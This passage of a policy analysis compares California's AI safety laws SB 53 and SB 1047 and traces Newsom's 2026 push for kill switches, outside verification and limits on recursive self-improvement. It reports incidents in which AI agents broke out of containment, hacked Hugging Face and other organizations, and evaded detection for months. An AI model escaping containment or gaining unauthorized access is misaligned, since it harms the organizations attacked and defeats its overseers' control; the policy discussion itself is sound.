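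The 2025 law bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Everyone else has only the general protections of labor law. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as contractors who worked on these risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower coverage to late amendments.

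Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of the disclosure and reporting rules, and only against large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis.

Both bills included CalCompute, a plan for a public cloud-computing cluster for researchers and others. SB 53 sets up a 14-member group to design it and report by January 1, 2027, but only if the Legislature provides money.

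SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also omits the kill switch, the annual audits and the requirement that large computing centers check who their customers are. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the computation threshold by regulation, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature make changes. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027.

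### One company under both bills

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue and no affiliates spends $150 million on computing to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model exceeds both of SB 1047's thresholds, so the company would have had all of that bill's duties. Under SB 53, the company is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low for it to count as a large frontier developer.

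| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it before training, publish a redacted copy and follow it | No requirement |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop the model before training begins | No requirement |
| Release | Test the model and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a short report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
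| Maximum civil penalty | $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, if it causes harm or an imminent threat | None |

The company would therefore have far fewer duties under SB 53 and would face no civil penalty for ignoring the reporting rules. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. If the company's revenue later passed $500 million, it would need a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

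SB 53 covers some models that SB 1047 would not have. At this company's prices, training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost $90 million. SB 53 would apply to that model, but SB 1047 would not have.

### Model size after the veto

Evidence from 2026 supports part of Newsom's argument about size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from the same computation. According to a clarification from Anthropic described in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure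 includes training after a model's initial run. SB 53 also counts that training.

Most of these Claude models are therefore not frontier models under California law, even though some were among the best in the world. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases them. It encourages but does not require companies to report critical incidents involving such models.

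The law still covers Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan said "most," which implies that some Claude models exceeded it. Anthropic would then need a safety framework and risk reports for those larger models. The whistleblower rules also protect staff who report catastrophic dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

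These models were general-purpose products from a leading company, not the "smaller, specialized models" of the veto message, and both bills would have missed them for the same reason. The Legislature anticipated some of this problem in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later need further legislation. A threshold based on capability would fit the purpose better, but companies and regulators would find it harder to apply before training.

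### The law's first year

SB 53's definition of an incident caused trouble sooner than its definition of a model. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. State officials said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The article, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, listed other cases the law did not cover, in which systems from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to other organizations.

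SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside both rules. SB 1047 would have covered autonomous behavior that no user had requested, as well as critical failures of a company's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It might well have covered the Hugging Face attack, if the model was large and expensive enough.

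Wiener said Newsom should have chosen the original bill. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Newsom had said that the law "does a little, not enough," according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group mainly complained that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

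In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues judged SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study. They called the law "a critical first step" because it generates evidence for later rules. They found that risks that were hypothetical when it passed had since been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases. They also wanted California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input.

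The study mainly explains how to carry out the law and doesn't measure whether companies became safer. Some of its writers also had a stake in the approach. Singer was a lead writer of the June 2025 report, and Cuéllar, who helped lead that project, had since joined Anthropic. But mandatory disclosure also had support outside that group. The conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

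Illinois followed California with a similar law, and New York amended its own in March 2026 to match SB 53 more closely, according to *The new frontier*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

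## Why did he seek stricter AI rules in his last months as governor?

Less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom began to pursue ideas he had rejected in 2024, including a kill switch. He gave his reasons in *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on September 18, 2026. People had apparently tried to create biological weapons with AI products. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, and some had gone undetected for months.

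Alarm about AI had been growing that month. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans," and former colleagues quickly agreed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, which several other industry leaders endorsed.

### Two laws on outside checks

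Earlier in September, Newsom had signed two laws on who may independently check AI systems. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organizations with enough technical expertise to assess AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. Newsom signed it on September 9, and the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* described it as the first framework of its kind in the country.

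Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Newsom signed both laws while many of the session's other AI bills were still awaiting his decision (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

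A verification organization might test whether a model could help someone attack the power grid, while an auditor might check whether an employer's software follows the state's rules on automated decisions. In N-9-26, Newsom raised but did not settle the question of whether the largest AI companies should have to let verification organizations in.

### What the September order did

The order set two deadlines for the Government Operations Agency, both after Newsom leaves office. By May 1, 2027, it must publish the criteria and procedures for organizations that want certification under SB 813. By December 1, 2027, it must finish the preparations that AB 1405 requires and begin carrying out the next part of that law.

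Newsom also gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to consult national experts and the Office of Emergency Services and recommend changes to state law. He asked about four in particular:

- **Auditors inside laboratories.** Large frontier developers would have to host a verification organization on site for periodic audits and evaluations.
- **Verified safety documents.** An outside organization's standards would govern checks on the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file.
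- **A kill switch.** Frontier models would need a means of shutting them down, and a verification organization would keep testing whether it worked.
- **Wider incident reporting.** The definition of a critical safety incident would include a range of cases in which a company loses control of its AI, including the recent ones.

Newsom ordered only recommendations, although his office announced that the order would "advance the creation of an AI kill switch." He asked whether requiring a kill switch was technically feasible and likely to work. He could not have imposed that requirement on companies by executive order.

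His office also described one proposal as having independent third parties write companies' safety plans, but the order itself only raised the possibility of having them verify the plans. The difference is substantial because an organization that wrote a plan could hardly judge it independently. Five days later, the office mentioned only verification in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

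### The November report

Newsom chose four advisers. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, had been the first White House chief digital officer. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, had been acting director of the White House science office. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, had long argued that governments should license private organizations to regulate AI, so the report's support for verification organizations was unsurprising.

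The Government Operations Agency produced the 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from Newsom's new advisers, who had two months. His previous advisers had taken about nine months to finish their report. Newsom released the new report on November 18 in Washington, D.C., according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

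The main recommendations, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes, would replace much of SB 53's reliance on companies' own judgment:

| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large frontier developers choose their own and must follow them | The state sets baseline standards |
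| Outside testing | Companies describe how they use outside evaluators | Independent testing is mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Companies have verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incidents | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury | Companies report a wider range of incidents |
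| Recursive self-improvement | No limit | The state has standby power to cap it |

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The new proposal would also let officials order a shutdown. Such an order would only work on copies that a company still controlled. Someone would also have to notice the danger, and agents have hacked other companies for months without being detected. The reporting and testing requirements would therefore matter at least as much as the shutdown power.

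The report also recommended that companies qualify as large frontier developers if they invest heavily in AI research and development, whatever their revenue. This would close SB 53's gap for well-funded companies with little revenue.

### Whether to cap self-improvement now

The most ambitious recommendation concerned recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use AI to help build new models, and the worry is that this process could speed up until people no longer understand or control it. The recommendation would let the state limit automated AI research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. But the officials wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

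They wanted the state to learn more about automated research and to hold a power in reserve, and they made monitoring that research the first priority for verification organizations. Starting with monitoring makes sense because a cap has to distinguish software that helps researchers from systems that replace them, and the state would need information from inside the companies to do that well.

AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a web page that asks Californians to call their officials, argues for imposing the cap now, on the grounds that AI moves faster than government and it may be too late to act once the danger is clear. The state's timetable gives this argument some force. A reserve power would be quicker to use than a new statute, but officials need reliable monitoring to know when to use it, and the criteria for certifying verification organizations aren't due until May 2027. However,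 a cap imposed before then would rest largely on what the companies chose to tell the state.

### How people responded

Safety groups were enthusiastic about the recommendations. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if they became law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project praised the proposed embedded evaluators and minimum standards. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

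The governor's office selected these comments, so they are weak evidence of how much opposition the plan faced, but some raise useful questions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had expected the kill-switch section to be "kind of silly," but found it useful on emergency powers. He also pointed out that the report left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the verification organizations. This matters because an organization that depends on an AI company for its fees has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expected disputes over cost, timing and the powers of the states.

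The AI industry was divided over regulation. Some of its leaders had supported a slowdown, and Newsom's office said AI chief executives were "begging for regulation." But leaders who supported a slowdown in general would not necessarily accept a California official's power to shut down a model. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress had opposed even SB 53, which does not grant that power.

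Trump made the broadest argument against slowing down. He wanted faster AI development because of competition from China, and he called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy," Kuang reported. California could not impose its cap on Chinese developers, so a strict limit might reduce American companies' lead. That is a reason to write the cap carefully or to seek national and international limits. It is a weaker objection to incident reports and outside testing, since a company can do both and still develop AI.

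### The dispute with Washington

Newsom wanted Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling." Under a federal floor, every company would have to meet minimum requirements and states could add their own, while a ceiling would prevent California from requiring more.

Republicans in Washington had tried to restrict state AI laws before the 2026 incidents. In June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's spending package, according to Government Technology. The Senate voted 99–1 the next month to remove the moratorium. That December, Trump signed an executive order that required the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a proposal for a federal law that would override many of those state laws.

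A president cannot cancel a state statute with an executive order. He needs Congress to pass a law that overrides it, or a court to find that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. In his order, Trump suggested arguing that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. That argument could matter for frontier AI, since a company usually sells the same model across the country.

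Courts have limited some of California's AI laws, but the rulings on election deepfakes concerned political content and what users post. Those rulings don't settle whether the state can regulate an AI developer's safety practices.

Newsom's strongest point was that if Washington overrode state AI laws without replacing them, AI companies would no longer be bound by the rules in California and other states that made them report dangerous incidents. His office said in September that no federal law required such reports.

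### A special session or a new governor

In September, the day before he signed N-9-26, Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session. At the Sacramento Press Club on November 23, he said, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He said he was "ready to go," but legislative leaders had to agree first.

Newsom could have called a session without the leaders, but he said he wanted to do something that would "produce a result." Three days later, they still hadn't publicly committed to one.

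On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that the order was meant to let agencies begin administrative work for AI bills that he thought could pass within months. There was no public sign of the order by December 8. Such an order could let agencies prepare staff and procedures, but not enforce bills that hadn't passed.

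Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report. On December 7, the day the new Legislature was sworn in, State Senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney introduced proposals. Attorney General Rob Bonta supported Becker's bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Bonta had sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of losing control of models it was developing and failing to disclose this promptly.

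Becker's bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The companies would file monthly safety reports for independent verification, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) instead says the office could impose limits after finding that progress threatened security or developers' control. The office could also delay a company's internal use of a new model or make the company use part of its computing power to reduce risks. The second description is closer to the standby power in Newsom's report.

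McNerney went further than the report with a bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Another of his bills would require continuous human oversight by outside evaluators. The wider package also covers safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Becerra will probably be the one to sign or veto these bills. Wolffe considered him more likely than Newsom to call a special session, if he decided one was necessary. Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature from January. He said he wanted standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, but he said he would go further where the evidence required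 it.

### What changed Newsom's mind

Newsom said he sought stricter rules because of evidence of new dangers. That is consistent with what he said when he vetoed SB 1047, that regulation should follow evidence about AI's capabilities. It is also consistent with N-9-26, in which he asked how to extend reporting to cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

But new evidence does not resolve his main objection to SB 1047 in 2024, which was that it concentrated on the largest models. Two years later, he asked for new duties on frontier models and large frontier developers. The incidents may have made that objection seem less important, since several involved systems from leading companies, but they didn't show that smaller models were safe.

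Kuang attributed the change to growing public alarm. The timing supports her explanation, because Newsom issued N-9-26 in the same month as the resignation at Anthropic and the industry's calls for a slowdown. Those calls also made regulation politically easier, since he could point to AI executives who were asking for it. But the Legislature had passed SB 813 by the end of August, so at least part of the move toward outside checks came before the alarm in September.

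A likely presidential campaign gave him another reason to act. He released a state report in Washington, attacked Trump in his announcements and presented California's rules as a national model. He would also leave Becerra with the cost and difficulty of carrying out those rules. But he already had national ambitions in 2024, when he vetoed the stricter bill, so ambition alone cannot explain the change.

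Newsom most likely sought stricter rules because the incidents strengthened both the case for regulation and public demand for it. The campaign probably influenced how he presented the proposals more than what was in them. He still had economic reasons for caution, since California had 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to his own order.
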